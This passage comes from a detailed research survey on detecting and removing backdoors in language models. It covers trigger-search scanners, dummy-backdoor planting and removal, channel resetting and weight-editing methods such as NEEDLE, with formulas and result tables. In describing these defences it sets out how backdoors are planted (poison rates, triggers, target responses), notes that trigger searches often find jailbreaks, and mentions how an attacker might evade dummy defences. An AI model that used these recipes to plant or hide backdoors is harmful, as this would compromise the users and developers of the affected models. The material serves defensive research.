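The owner can't read a perturbation of the activations as text. If the owner could translate it into words, they could check whether the model has a backdoor and then use OSFT, which worked very well in the SANDE experiments when the trigger was known.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues attempted such a translation. They assumed the defender knows the harmful action and that the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028, rather than an arbitrary string. Much like BEEAR's inner step, they trained vectors that make the model take the action when added to its activations. They compared these vectors with the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into components people can often interpret. This recovered the trigger in toy models but failed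 in more realistic ones, possibly because a vector can produce the action without representing the condition that normally leads to it.

### BAIT: searching for the target response

BAIT, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues presented in 2025, searches for the target response instead of the trigger. There are too many possible responses to test one by one, but poisoned training leaves a trace that greatly narrows the search.

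Suppose the target response consists of the tokens $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_k$. Training on poisoned data makes the first token likely when the trigger *t* is present, but it also makes each later token likely given the ones before it:

$$p_\theta(r_{j+1}\mid t,x,r_1,\ldots,r_j)\approx 1.$$

Clean examples rarely contain the beginning of the target response, so the model has little data from which to learn that these later links should depend on the trigger, and they can remain strong without it. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to a set of clean prompts and lets the model continue. A continuation that is unusually likely for many unrelated prompts may be the target response. BAIT has to try only about 32,000 starting tokens for Llama2, and it needs no gradients because it uses the probabilities of output tokens.

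This approach works best when the response is fixed and unusual. A response like "You are stupid" is harder to find because many normal answers begin with "You" and then continue differently, which weakens the link between "You" and "are". A clean model will also complete "Once upon" the same way after almost any prompt, so a scanner has to distinguish planted phrases from common expressions. If the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests or write insecure code, the response may have no fixed sequence of tokens.

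BAIT detects backdoors but does not repair the model. It produces the output SANDE needs to begin, so the two could be combined.

### Microsoft's scanner: extracting the poisoned data

Microsoft's scanner, described in *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026), looks for the trigger in what the model has memorised. Earlier researchers had found that simple prompts can make a language model reproduce some of its fine-tuning data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and that similar prompts can often extract a whole example, including the trigger, the prompt and the target response.

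The scanner collects many such outputs and looks for recurring pieces of text. It then inserts each piece into prompts and ranks the pieces by how they affect the model's output probabilities and its attention, the mechanism through which each token draws information from others. A real trigger should produce a recognisable pattern in both. The defender needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know the trigger or the target response in advance.

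According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed target responses, or 87.8%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In a separate test on six models with backdoors that produced insecure code, where the response varies, the scanner found a working trigger in most of them.

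Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13. If only ten of 1,000 models on a model-sharing site had backdoors, such a scanner would correctly flag about nine but also flag about 50 clean ones. Microsoft's announcement of the research, *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), describes it as groundwork for a practical scanner.

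The scanner is also limited to certain triggers. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that it assumes one fixed phrase placed before every prompt, so it doesn't extend to triggers spread through the prompt or placed in varying positions. A trigger that is a style or topic has no fixed wording to recur in the extracted text. An attacker may also train the model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger, which makes it harder to reconstruct from fragments. Microsoft's reported results are for detection and reconstruction. A reconstructed trigger could be used for OSFT, but the success of that repair would have to be measured separately.

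### Is a working trigger the attacker's trigger?

A search can find an input that produces the unwanted behaviour and still miss the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues studied this problem in about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assume a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour is unwanted, but has no training data, no clean reference model and no information about the trigger.

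Three methods that use gradients to search for a prompt all failed to recover the planted trigger and found jailbreaks instead. This supports the worry about BEEAR's inner step, since a search for anything that produces compliance may find a general weakness in the model's safety training.

A simple look-up by Hughes and colleagues did better. They added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This test shows how well a defender can recognise a trigger, but not how well they can find one, because Hughes and colleagues included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate at the correct position.

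In some models, even recognizing the trigger failed. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token produced harmful compliance 53% of the time, so a high ASR was weak evidence that a token was the trigger. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe". In a backdoored Qwen3-4B model that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, the real trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That may help an owner decide not to use the model, but it doesn't help repair it.

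They also propose a test to separate triggers from jailbreaks. It measures how strongly the input and the weights jointly affect the model's internal signal for refusal. Let *B* be the strength of that signal and let $\sigma_1$ be the largest singular value of the matrix of mixed derivatives $\partial^2 B/\partial\theta\,\partial x$, which is large when a small change to the input can greatly alter how the weights affect refusal. For a candidate trigger *c*, the test calculates

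$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without }c)}.$$

The idea is that a backdoor bypasses the usual refusal mechanism, which lowers $\sigma_1$, while a jailbreak still works through that mechanism. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. However, the paper's method description gives the cut-off as 0.70, so it would be worth testing a cut-off chosen in advance on new models.

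Not every unplanted trigger is a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to respond to phrases related to Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the behaviour, with ASRs of up to 97%. Both names lowered $\sigma_1$ sharply, as a real trigger would. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original triggers produced harmful responses in backdoored models. Training against such a trigger could still help remove the backdoor if the trigger activates the same link as the original, whereas training against a jailbreak is much less likely to affect that link.

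A search can also make the opposite error and miss a real backdoor despite finding clues to its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a Llama-2 model that repeats a hateful phrase when the prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The search ranked prompts about deployment first, but none of them activated the backdoor. In one of the models from the BEEAR tests, whose trigger is a passage from Shakespeare, the search identified archaic role-play as suspicious but again did not activate the backdoor. An automated scanner that keeps only working triggers would discard these clues, while a person who saw them might guess what to try next.

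### Training a model to report its own trigger

A more direct approach is to ask the model what its trigger is. This usually fails because poisoned data trains a model to respond to the trigger but not to name it. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), Shen and colleagues use reinforcement learning to teach the model to name its trigger by reasoning about its own behaviour and working backwards from a harmful output. They call the result backdoor self-awareness, though in practice it means the model can write out the trigger accurately.

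The training adapts trigger inversion by having the model propose candidate triggers in words. This could make the search more efficient than trying random tokens, because the model's weights already contain information about the trigger. The defender can also easily test a proposed trigger by putting it in front of new prompts. But if training rewards any phrase that produces the harmful behaviour, it will also reward jailbreaks, and the model may learn to write those instead. The defender must also recognise the harmful outputs, so the method still requires some idea of what the attacker wanted.

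Shen and colleagues also use the triggers that the model reports to defend against the backdoor, a step that BAIT and Microsoft's scanner do not include. Both of their defence strategies depend on accurate reports, since training against a wrong but similar phrase could leave the model responding only to the exact trigger, as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

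## Can planting and removing a known backdoor also remove an unknown one?

A defender can plant a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then remove it with OSFT. Removing it may also weaken the attacker's backdoor if the two rely on some of the same internal mechanisms. SANDE's parrot prompt stands in for the unknown trigger, but it comes from an optimisation that may not find the backdoor. A dummy backdoor is a real backdoor that the defender creates with the same kind of training the attacker used.

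Several teams tested this idea in 2025 and 2026. Removing one backdoor often weakens others and sometimes almost eliminates them. The results are less consistent when the two backdoors make the model do different things, and an owner who has never seen the unknown backdoor's response can't easily plant a backdoor with a matching one.

### Do different triggers change a model in similar ways?

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, published in June 2026, Iwahana and colleagues first measured how much different backdoors have in common. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activation at layer ℓ for the last token of a prompt *x*, and let $g(x,t)$ be the same prompt with trigger *t* applied. The trigger-activated change is the average difference over a set *D* of prompts, 50 in this case:

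$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_\ell(g(x,t))-h_\ell(x)\big).$$

Subtracting the activation without the trigger removes much of the request's own effect. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between the changes two triggers caused at each layer.

All the backdoors in this comparison were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Their triggers were words or strings, styles, and sentence structures. For two triggers of the same type, such as Bible style and Shakespeare style, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types, such as a word and a style, it was 0.6 to 0.8. The similarity varied much more in the early layers, as expected if those layers mostly process the surface of the text. A similarity of 0.6 is high for vectors with thousands of dimensions, but it still leaves 64% of one change's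 squared length outside the direction of the other.

The similarity might only reflect the answers, because both triggers make the model start writing much the same harmful text. Iwahana and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For four of 99 prompts, the two triggers led to clearly different answers, but the similarity stayed high. For 16 prompts, both triggers and an ordinary jailbreak suffix, made without changing the weights, led to nearly the same answer, but the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak.

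The samples are small, and both backdoors came from the same training run. The second check is still encouraging, because it suggests that a planted backdoor is a closer match for the attacker's backdoor than the jailbreaks a search like BEEAR's may find.

### Planting and removing with 200 examples

Repairing a finished model takes two stages. To plant the dummy backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues trained the model on 200 harmful requests that contained the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on 200 harmful requests without it, paired with refusals. To remove the dummy, they trained the model on 200 "BadMagic" requests paired with refusals. Each stage made five passes over its data and updated only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The two stages took less than nine minutes in total on one graphics processor.

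The table shows the ASR for the attacker's trigger, which the defender never used, and the MT-Bench score before and after the repair.

| Model | Attacker's trigger | ASR as received | ASR after planting | ASR after removal | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random string | 83.84% | 80.81% | 1.01% | 5.30 → 5.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Style | 92.93% | 91.92% | 7.07% | 5.21 → 5.42 |
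| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence structure | 77.78% | 79.80% | 2.02% | 5.04 → 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random string | 84.85% | 87.88% | 1.01% | 5.22 → 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Style | 87.88% | 93.94% | 3.03% | 5.05 → 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sentence structure | 74.75% | 79.80% | 1.01% | 5.16 → 5.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Random string | 77.78% | 88.89% | 0.00% | 4.63 → 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Style | 86.87% | 91.92% | 1.01% | 4.58 → 4.04 |
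| Mistral-7B | Sentence structure | 54.55% | 61.62% | 0.00% | 4.60 → 4.16 |

Planting the known backdoor alone left the attacker's backdoor intact, so the drop in attack success came from the removal stage. Llama and Qwen kept their utility, but Mistral lost about half a point on MT-Bench each time. Each case was run once on 99 test prompts, so 1.01% is a single prompt.

The dummy trigger did not have to resemble the attacker's. When the researchers used a style or a sentence structure as the dummy instead of a word, the ASR after removal was at most 2.02% in every combination. A developer who distrusts a fine-tuning dataset can also mix the dummy examples into it and run the removal stage afterwards. With this approach, a single dummy lowered the ASR of three unknown backdoors in the same model to between 0% and 4.04%.

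### How much of this is due to the dummy?

The removal data contains only refusals to harmful requests, the behaviour the attacker had switched off. Sanderson and colleagues had already removed a backdoor of this kind with clean preference data alone. But here, fine-tuning on refusals alone, with the same learning rate and number of passes, left attack success rates between 24% and 88% on the three Llama models. The dummy method clearly helps more than the refusals alone, most of all against the style trigger.

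It is less clear which part of the method removes the unknown backdoor. Planting might expose a mechanism the two backdoors share, or training the model to refuse requests with an odd word in them might be enough. The Llama model with the random-string backdoor already complied with 33% of "BadMagic" requests when the defender received it, compared with 5% of requests without any trigger. Removal training could therefore have weakened the attacker's backdoor even without the planting stage. In the other two Llama models, "BadMagic" had little effect beforehand, so planting was probably more important there. Running the removal stage on the received models without planting would show whether planting is necessary.

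The style results also have a measurement problem. Before any repair, the nine received models were scored as complying with 72% to 86% of harmful requests in Bible style, although nobody had planted a Bible-style backdoor. An older language model had rewritten the requests and may have blurred their meaning, so some answers may have counted as successes only because they contained no refusal phrase. This may also explain some of the high ASR for Shakespeare style. After the repair, the models refused almost all such requests, but MT-Bench would not show whether they had also begun to refuse harmless requests in archaic English.

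Two other tests don't depend on refusals. In one, the attacker's trigger made Mistral begin its answer with "You are stupid". The dummy method lowered the ASR from between 96% and 100% to at most 3%, and lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.6 to 0.7 points. The dummy backdoor trained the model to produce the same insult, so the defender needed about as much information as SANDE requires. In the other test, the trigger made the model give wrong answers to maths problems. The dummy method raised Llama's accuracy with the attacker's trigger from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to its 72.0% without a trigger. It raised Mistral's from 0.5% to 46.0%, but lowered Mistral's accuracy without a trigger from 53.5% to 45.5%.

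### The dummy must match the attacker's aim

Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim, such as harmful compliance or insults, but not the trigger. To test what happens when the defender is wrong about the aim, they planted a dummy backdoor that produced insults in models whose unknown backdoor produced harmful compliance. The removal step disabled the dummy in all three models. The unknown backdoor's attack success rate fell from 79.80% to 61.62% in Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% in Qwen, but rose from 82.83% to 83.84% in Mistral.

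They conclude that the shared mechanism depends on the aim. But changing the dummy's aim also changed the removal data, which now contained normal answers to ordinary requests and no refusals. The removal may have failed because the two backdoors had little in common, or because the new data no longer covered the attacker's behaviour. Adding refusals without any trigger to the insult dummy's removal data would help distinguish these explanations, especially if the results were compared with a run using the refusals alone.

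The researchers did not test an attacker who expects this defence. They argue that such an attacker is at a disadvantage because the defender chooses the dummy after receiving the model. They acknowledge, however, that the attacker could design a backdoor to produce activation changes unlike those of any likely dummy.

### Eight backdoors in one model

Bouger and colleagues, also in June 2026, covered a wider range of behaviours. They planted eight backdoors in the same model, in four classes:

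- Language: the model continues in French or in German.
- Sentiment: it describes a positive or a negative situation.
- Fixed phrase: it writes "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
- Letter case: it writes only capitals or only lowercase letters.

They used two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen and Llama, they planted all eight backdoors by continuing pretraining on web text for 50 steps, with 1% of the examples poisoned for each backdoor. Each removal run started from the backdoored model and targeted one backdoor, whose trigger appeared in 1% of the examples. A 20-step run included about 205 triggered examples, similar to the 200 that Iwahana and colleagues used, but mixed with about 20,000 clean ones. A control run on clean web text alone left the backdoors as strong as before, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the results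 below.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French backdoor. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Most of these effects worked in both directions. The transfer between French and letter case is notable because the two behaviours look quite different, although both change the form of the text rather than its subject.

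The fixed phrases were the exception in every model. They stayed almost fully active after the other removals, but removing a fixed phrase did weaken some of the other backdoors. "BOB" and "ALICE" did not affect each other equally either. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed phrase relies on a broader or more robust mechanism. It may also be a stronger backdoor, because the same four words follow the trigger every time and the model can learn to give them a probability near 1, whereas a French continuation is different for every text. That probability can fall a long way before the ASR does, so measuring it would show whether the other removals had any effect.

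### Comparing one removal with another

To explain why some removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues compared what each one does inside the model. Take prompts that end with the trigger of backdoor *b*. For each component *c* of the model (an attention head or an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately), let $\bar d_{i,c}$ be the average distance between the component's activations before and after removal run *i*. The Cross Activation Shift Distance adds up the differences between this run and the one that removed *b* directly:

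$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,b}=\sum_{c}\big|\bar d_{i,c}-\bar d_{b,c}\big|.$$

A low value means that removing the other backdoor changed each component by about as much as removing *b* did. Lower values went with lower ASRs, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 for the larger Gaperon model. The relation resembled a threshold, in that the ASR stayed high while the distance shrank, then dropped sharply. For the French backdoor in the larger Llama model, the removals that succeeded were those that ended at a distance below 300.

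The correlation supports the idea of shared machinery but can't establish it. The formula compares only the size of each change, so two removals that push a component in opposite directions can have a distance of zero. The researchers also measured activations at the last token, where the model is about to begin its continuation. Any removal that makes the model continue in English will tend to produce activations like those after direct removal, so a low distance may partly result from successful transfer. The correlation also depends on the choice of distance. It fell from 0.90 to 0.73 for the larger Qwen model when Euclidean distance replaced cosine distance. A defender can't use CASD to check a repair, because calculating it requires the unknown trigger.

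All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, which may have made transfer easier. In another test, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The researchers attribute the limited transfer to their choice of backdoors and suggest that French and letter case would have made a better pair. Iwahana and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that removal can transfer between triggers of different forms, since their dummy word worked against triggers based on style and sentence structure.

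### Can a late dummy weaken a backdoor from pretraining?

The Gaperon models can be used to test this because their French and German backdoors date from the original pretraining, while Bouger and colleagues added the other six afterwards. Removing the lowercase backdoor, one of those six, also reduced the attack success rate of the two language backdoors, and removing a language backdoor weakened the lowercase one. A defender who received such a model would likewise face an old backdoor from pretraining and have only a newly planted one to work with.

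So far the evidence comes from one favourable pairing, and the defender would have had to choose lowercase text without knowing that the attacker's backdoor switched languages. The ASR also dropped at a different distance for the older backdoors, so a threshold learned on planted backdoors might not apply to them.

Planting backdoors by continued pretraining can itself lower a model's MMLU score. Fifty steps use up to 210 million tokens, and the larger Qwen model's score fell from 74.7 to 70.0 during planting, while the larger Llama model lost only about a point. Bouger and colleagues attribute the Qwen drop to the additional web text rather than to the backdoors. The removal runs then left the Qwen model's score between 69.5 and 69.8.

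### Drawing the attacker's trigger towards the planted ones

An earlier method tried to increase transfer. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, planted two backdoors that gave the same harmless response, "What can I say". In their main example, the attacker's trigger made the model begin its answer with "Aha". During planting, an extra loss term pulled the final-layer activations for the two planted triggers together. If $h_i$ is the activation for an example with the first trigger, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average activations for each trigger, the term includes

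$$\|h_i-\mu_1\|_2^2+\|h_i-\mu_2\|_2^2,$$

and the same for the second trigger. The defender then trained the model to give correct answers to prompts with the planted triggers.

The attacker's trigger does not appear in any of this data, but prompts containing it lay close to prompts with the planted triggers in a two-dimensional plot of final-layer activations. Lin and colleagues explain that the new response overwrites the old one even for the unknown trigger, so correcting the new response corrects both. Such plots can distort distances, so the ASRs are better evidence. On SST-2, a sentiment classification task, the average ASR fell from 95.60% to 5.88% in Mistral, from 94.98% to 2.92% in Llama and from 99.33% to 4.42% in Qwen. Clean fine-tuning left ASRs of 41.47%, 90.29% and 89.58%, so the clean data can't account for most of the drop in Llama and Qwen.

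### Looking for the weights that backdoors share

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, use planted backdoors to decide which parts of the suspect model to reset, rather than relying on transfer during removal. They planted a backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat and then undid some of the resulting weight changes. Undoing all the attention changes left the backdoor working, while undoing the MLP changes removed it. The changes were highly redundant, and the backdoor survived unless they undid the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive layers, or in four to six layers if they undid the attention changes there too. It even survived when they shuffled the MLP changes between layers.

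The repair starts from six pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, the defender trains one copy on clean data and the other on the same clean data plus poisoned examples with a new trigger and response. The difference between the two copies, $\Delta_i$, isolates what the poison did. Any backdoor already in the suspect model is present in both copies and should largely cancel out. Each channel *j*, a small group of weights within a layer, then gets the score

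$$s_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Delta_{i,j}\|_2+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\}.$$

The first part measures how far the poison moved the channel, and the second measures whether the direction was the same in different pairs. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the defender resets the highest-scoring 3% of MLP channels to random starting values, then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples.

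Li and Kim tested five attacks on each of two behaviours. For backdoors that made the smaller model refuse ordinary requests, the average ASR fell from 82.01% to 6.67%, compared with 51.40% after CROW. The 13-billion-parameter model was harder to repair, and its average fell only from 84.75% to 26.46%. For backdoors that changed the sentiment of answers, the final averages were lower, at 2.10% and 3.20%, but three of the five attacks on the smaller model started with ASRs below 14%. In one sentiment test, the MT-Bench score rose from 3.52 for the backdoored model to 5.68, compared with 6.27 for the clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 5.76 but did not reduce the ASR.

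The method also works when the suspect part is a LoRA adapter; the defender sets some of the adapter's MLP updates to zero. The choice of channels matters. In one comparison, on refusal backdoors in the smaller model, selecting parts of the adapter at random before fine-tuning left an average ASR of 65.36%, while selecting them by score left 10.76%.

Agreement between the pairs matters less in choosing channels than the idea of a common signature suggests. In a test on one refusal backdoor, ranking channels by the size of the change alone gave an ASR of 10.26%, compared with 10.66% for the full score and 77.04% for agreement alone. The full score did preserve about half a point more accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. Using six pairs instead of one lowered the ASR from 40.91% to 10.66%, but agreement may not explain the improvement, because averaging over more pairs would also reduce noise in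 the measured size of the change. The highest-scoring channels might be those that change easily in any narrow fine-tuning. Training some pairs on a harmless habit that needs no trigger would show whether the score picks out anything specific to backdoors.

*Plato's Form* (2026) describes a related method, ProtoPurify, which builds a typical pattern of backdoor changes from pairs of clean and backdoored models, finds the layers that match it, and suppresses only the matching part of the suspect model's weights. The paper also reports that ProtoPurify preserved utility when applied to clean models. This matters because an owner who only suspects a backdoor will sometimes repair a model that never had one.

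### Keeping the planted backdoor

*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) plants a backdoor and never removes it. The method is for a defender who has to fine-tune a model on data that may be poisoned. The defender adds a harmless trigger to 20% to 30% of the examples and gives them new labels. If the original labels are 0 and 1, triggered examples get 2 in place of 0 and 3 in place of 1. For free-text tasks, the defender puts a fixed prefix before the correct answer. Once the model is in use, the defender adds the harmless trigger to every input and converts the new labels back to the original ones.

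The attacker's poison links the hidden trigger to an old label, while the defender's trigger steers the model towards the new ones. On SST-2, the success rates of six attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fell from nearly 100% to between 4.06% and 10.7%, and that of one attack on Qwen3-8B fell from 100% to 0.33%. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed around 96%, so a few percentage points of the remaining success rates may be ordinary mistakes. The defender also accepts only the new labels as output, which helps in classification but has no equivalent in free text.

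P2P suppresses the backdoor during use but isn't designed to erase it, so the attacker's backdoor may still be active when someone runs the model without the harmless trigger. That could be acceptable for a company that controls every input, but not for one that publishes the weights.

### How similar do the two aims have to be?

Studies conflict on whether removing a planted backdoor also removes one with a different behaviour. In Iwahana and colleagues' test, removing a planted backdoor that produced insults did little against one that made the model comply with harmful requests. In Bouger and colleagues' models, however, removing a backdoor that changed letter case suppressed one that switched the language. Backdoors that produced a fixed phrase resisted removal in those models, but Lin and colleagues removed one by planting another.

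Part of the disagreement may come from how strongly each team trained. Bouger and colleagues found that transfer grew with the learning rate and with the share of removal examples that contained a trigger, which was only 1% in their main tests. More intensive training might have removed the fixed phrases too, though at a greater risk to utility. Lin and colleagues also added a training term to make triggers converge, and in their main example both the planted backdoors and the attacker's put a stock phrase before a short answer or in place of it. Their result shows that the wording need not match, but it is weaker evidence on whether planting and removing a dummy backdoor that produces insults could restore refusals.

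What the model has to learn during removal may matter more than how the behaviours look. In Bouger and colleagues' tests, every removal taught the model to continue the same web text as if the trigger were absent, which corrects changes of both language and letter case. But restoring refusals requires the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and it got no practice at that from the insult dummy's removal data.

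Li and Kim do not require the defender to know the attacker's aim, and they deliberately vary the responses they plant. In their illustration, however, the four planted responses and the attacker's response are all different insults, so the example does not involve different aims.

An owner who doesn't know the attacker's aim could plant several dummy backdoors, for instance for harmful compliance, unwanted refusals, insults and insecure code, and remove them together. Iwahana and colleagues propose this but warn that it would take more computation and might reduce the model's utility. A proper test would use an attack whose aim none of the dummies share, and compare the result with training on the same clean answers without planting anything.

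## Can a backdoor be cut out of the weights directly?

Most of the methods so far repair a model by training it, which also changes weights that have little to do with the backdoor. A defender can reduce these side effects by instead calculating a change to the weights and applying it once. The calculation requires a direction in the model's activations that carries the backdoor, and the most reliable way to measure it is to run the model with the trigger. Direct editing therefore rarely solves the problem of an unknown trigger.

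### Weight orthogonalisation

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running vector of activations called the residual stream. An attention or MLP component with internal activations *z* adds *Wz* to the stream, where *W* is its output matrix.

Suppose a trigger works by adding something to the stream in one particular direction. The defender can estimate this direction by running prompts with and without the trigger and comparing the average activations, $\mu_t$ and $\mu_o$:

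$$r=\frac{\mu_t-\mu_o}{\|\mu_t-\mu_o\|}.$$

Dividing by the length of the difference gives *r* a length of 1. The part of the component's output that lies along *r* is then $r\,r^{\top}Wz$. Subtracting it leaves

$$Wz-r\,r^{\top}Wz=(W-r\,r^{\top}W)\,z,$$

so the defender can make the subtraction permanent by replacing *W* with $W'=W-r\,r^{\top}W$. Because $r^{\top}r=1$, the product $r^{\top}W'$ is zero, and the component can no longer write anything along *r*, whatever the input.

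Take a stream with only two numbers, whose average is (2, 1) without the trigger and (5, 5) with it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *r* = (0.6, 0.8). For one example of *W*, the edit gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}-0.8&0.8\\0.6&-0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

If a triggered prompt produces *z* = (1, 1), the original component writes (3, 4), which is exactly the trigger's shift, and the edited one writes (0, 0). If an ordinary prompt produces *z* = (1, 0), the original writes (1, 3) and the edited one writes (−0.8, 0.6). The edit changes this output too because part of it was along *r*. A real model's stream has thousands of dimensions, so one direction is a much smaller part of it, but losing that direction can still do harm if the model uses it for something else.

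### NEEDLE: removing the backdoor but keeping refusals

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, found that the backdoor directions in their models partly overlapped with directions that control whether the model refuses harmful requests. Plain orthogonalisation removed most of one insult backdoor in Gemma but also raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by 14 percentage points.

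Their method, NEEDLE, protects refusals while it edits. At each layer, the defender measures the backdoor direction *b* from the model's triggered and ordinary responses. The defender also compares refusals with compliant answers to harmful prompts, which gives four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix *R*. The edit is

$$W^{(1)}=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b,$$

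where *u* is the part of *b* that is perpendicular to all four refusal directions. The component then writes nothing along *b*, while what it writes along the refusal directions stays the same.

In the two-dimensional example, let (1, 0) be the only refusal direction. Then *u* = (0, 0.8), and the edited matrix has rows (1, 2) and (−0.75, −1.5). The first row, which carries the refusal signal, is unchanged, and the output along *b* is still zero. The change to the weights is a quarter larger than before because its size is proportional to 1/‖*u*‖. If the backdoor lay entirely within the refusal directions, *u* would be zero and no such edit would exist.

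NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Editing one layer alters the input to the next, so the defender remeasures the activations after each edit and fits a small correction that brings the refusal signal back towards its original value. On the insult backdoor, protecting a single refusal direction reduced the rise in harmful answers from 14.0 to 11.6 points. Protecting four reduced it to 7.1, and working layer by layer reduced it to 5.8.

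Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. They planted six backdoors in each model, combining two types of trigger with three behaviours: an insult, an unwanted refusal, and code containing a secret access key. They compared NEEDLE with ordinary fine-tuning, OSFT, CROW and BD-VAX, Li and Kim's method of resetting suspicious channels. Each cell below gives the averages over the six backdoors, with Gemma first and Qwen second.

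| Method | ASR | Loss of capability | Change in harmful answers, points | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.50% / 99.08% | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67% / 5.00% | 0.5% / 0.7% | +4.0 / −3.7 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.25% / 65.42% | −0.8% / −2.0% | +1.4 / −2.4 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| OSFT | 29.42% / 29.58% | −0.7% / −1.9% | +6.0 / +3.4 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.00% / 63.25% | 14.8% / 4.5% | +19.8 / +3.6 | 0.64 / 0.38 |
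| BD-VAX | 37.58% / 27.75% | −1.6% / −3.9% | +6.5 / +1.4 | 0.73 / 0.69 |

A negative loss of capability means that the model improved. KL divergence measures how far the repair shifts the model's next-token probabilities on clean prompts. NEEDLE shifts them much less than any of the training methods do, so it better preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

NEEDLE's advantage over OSFT in ASR is less clear than the averages suggest. Both methods assume the same knowledge of the trigger, and OSFT lowered the ASR to 1% or less in all eight tests with insults or refusals, beating NEEDLE in seven. OSFT's average is high only because it left the four code backdoors at 84% to 91.5%, while NEEDLE reduced them all to 0%. But OSFT trained on general instructions with the trigger inserted, whereas NEEDLE measured its direction on coding prompts. OSFT's code result may be another case of training data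 that did not cover the planted behaviour. Training OSFT on coding prompts would test this.

Refusal backdoors are the hardest for NEEDLE to remove, with ASRs of up to 6.5% remaining in Gemma and 15.5% in Qwen. Kim and colleagues expected this, because the attacker's target is a refusal and part of it lies in the directions NEEDLE protects. OSFT left an ASR of only 0.5%, but it raised the share of harmful requests the models answered by 12 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. Training a model not to refuse when the trigger is present apparently also made it refuse less in general.

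NEEDLE needs no training or clean reference model, but the defender must know both the trigger and where the attacker inserts it. Kim and colleagues present NEEDLE as a complement to tools that recover triggers, such as the Microsoft scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues. However, the NEEDLE results are for an exact trigger, and a recovered one may be only approximately right.

### Cutting a backdoor out of an adapter

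Many people share LoRA adapters rather than whole models. An adapter adds a product of two thin matrices, Δ*W* = *BA*, to each weight matrix it modifies. Any backdoor that came with the adapter must be in that product. Fu and Gao (2026) confirmed in *Suppression Is Not Erasure* that setting *B* to zero reduced the ASR to 0%, but this also removes whatever the user wanted from the adapter.

Projection tries to keep the rest. Fu and Gao describe a method by Li and Kim that removes suspicious directions from both ends of the adapter:

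$$\Delta W'=(I-UU^{\top})\,\Delta W\,(I-VV^{\top}).$$

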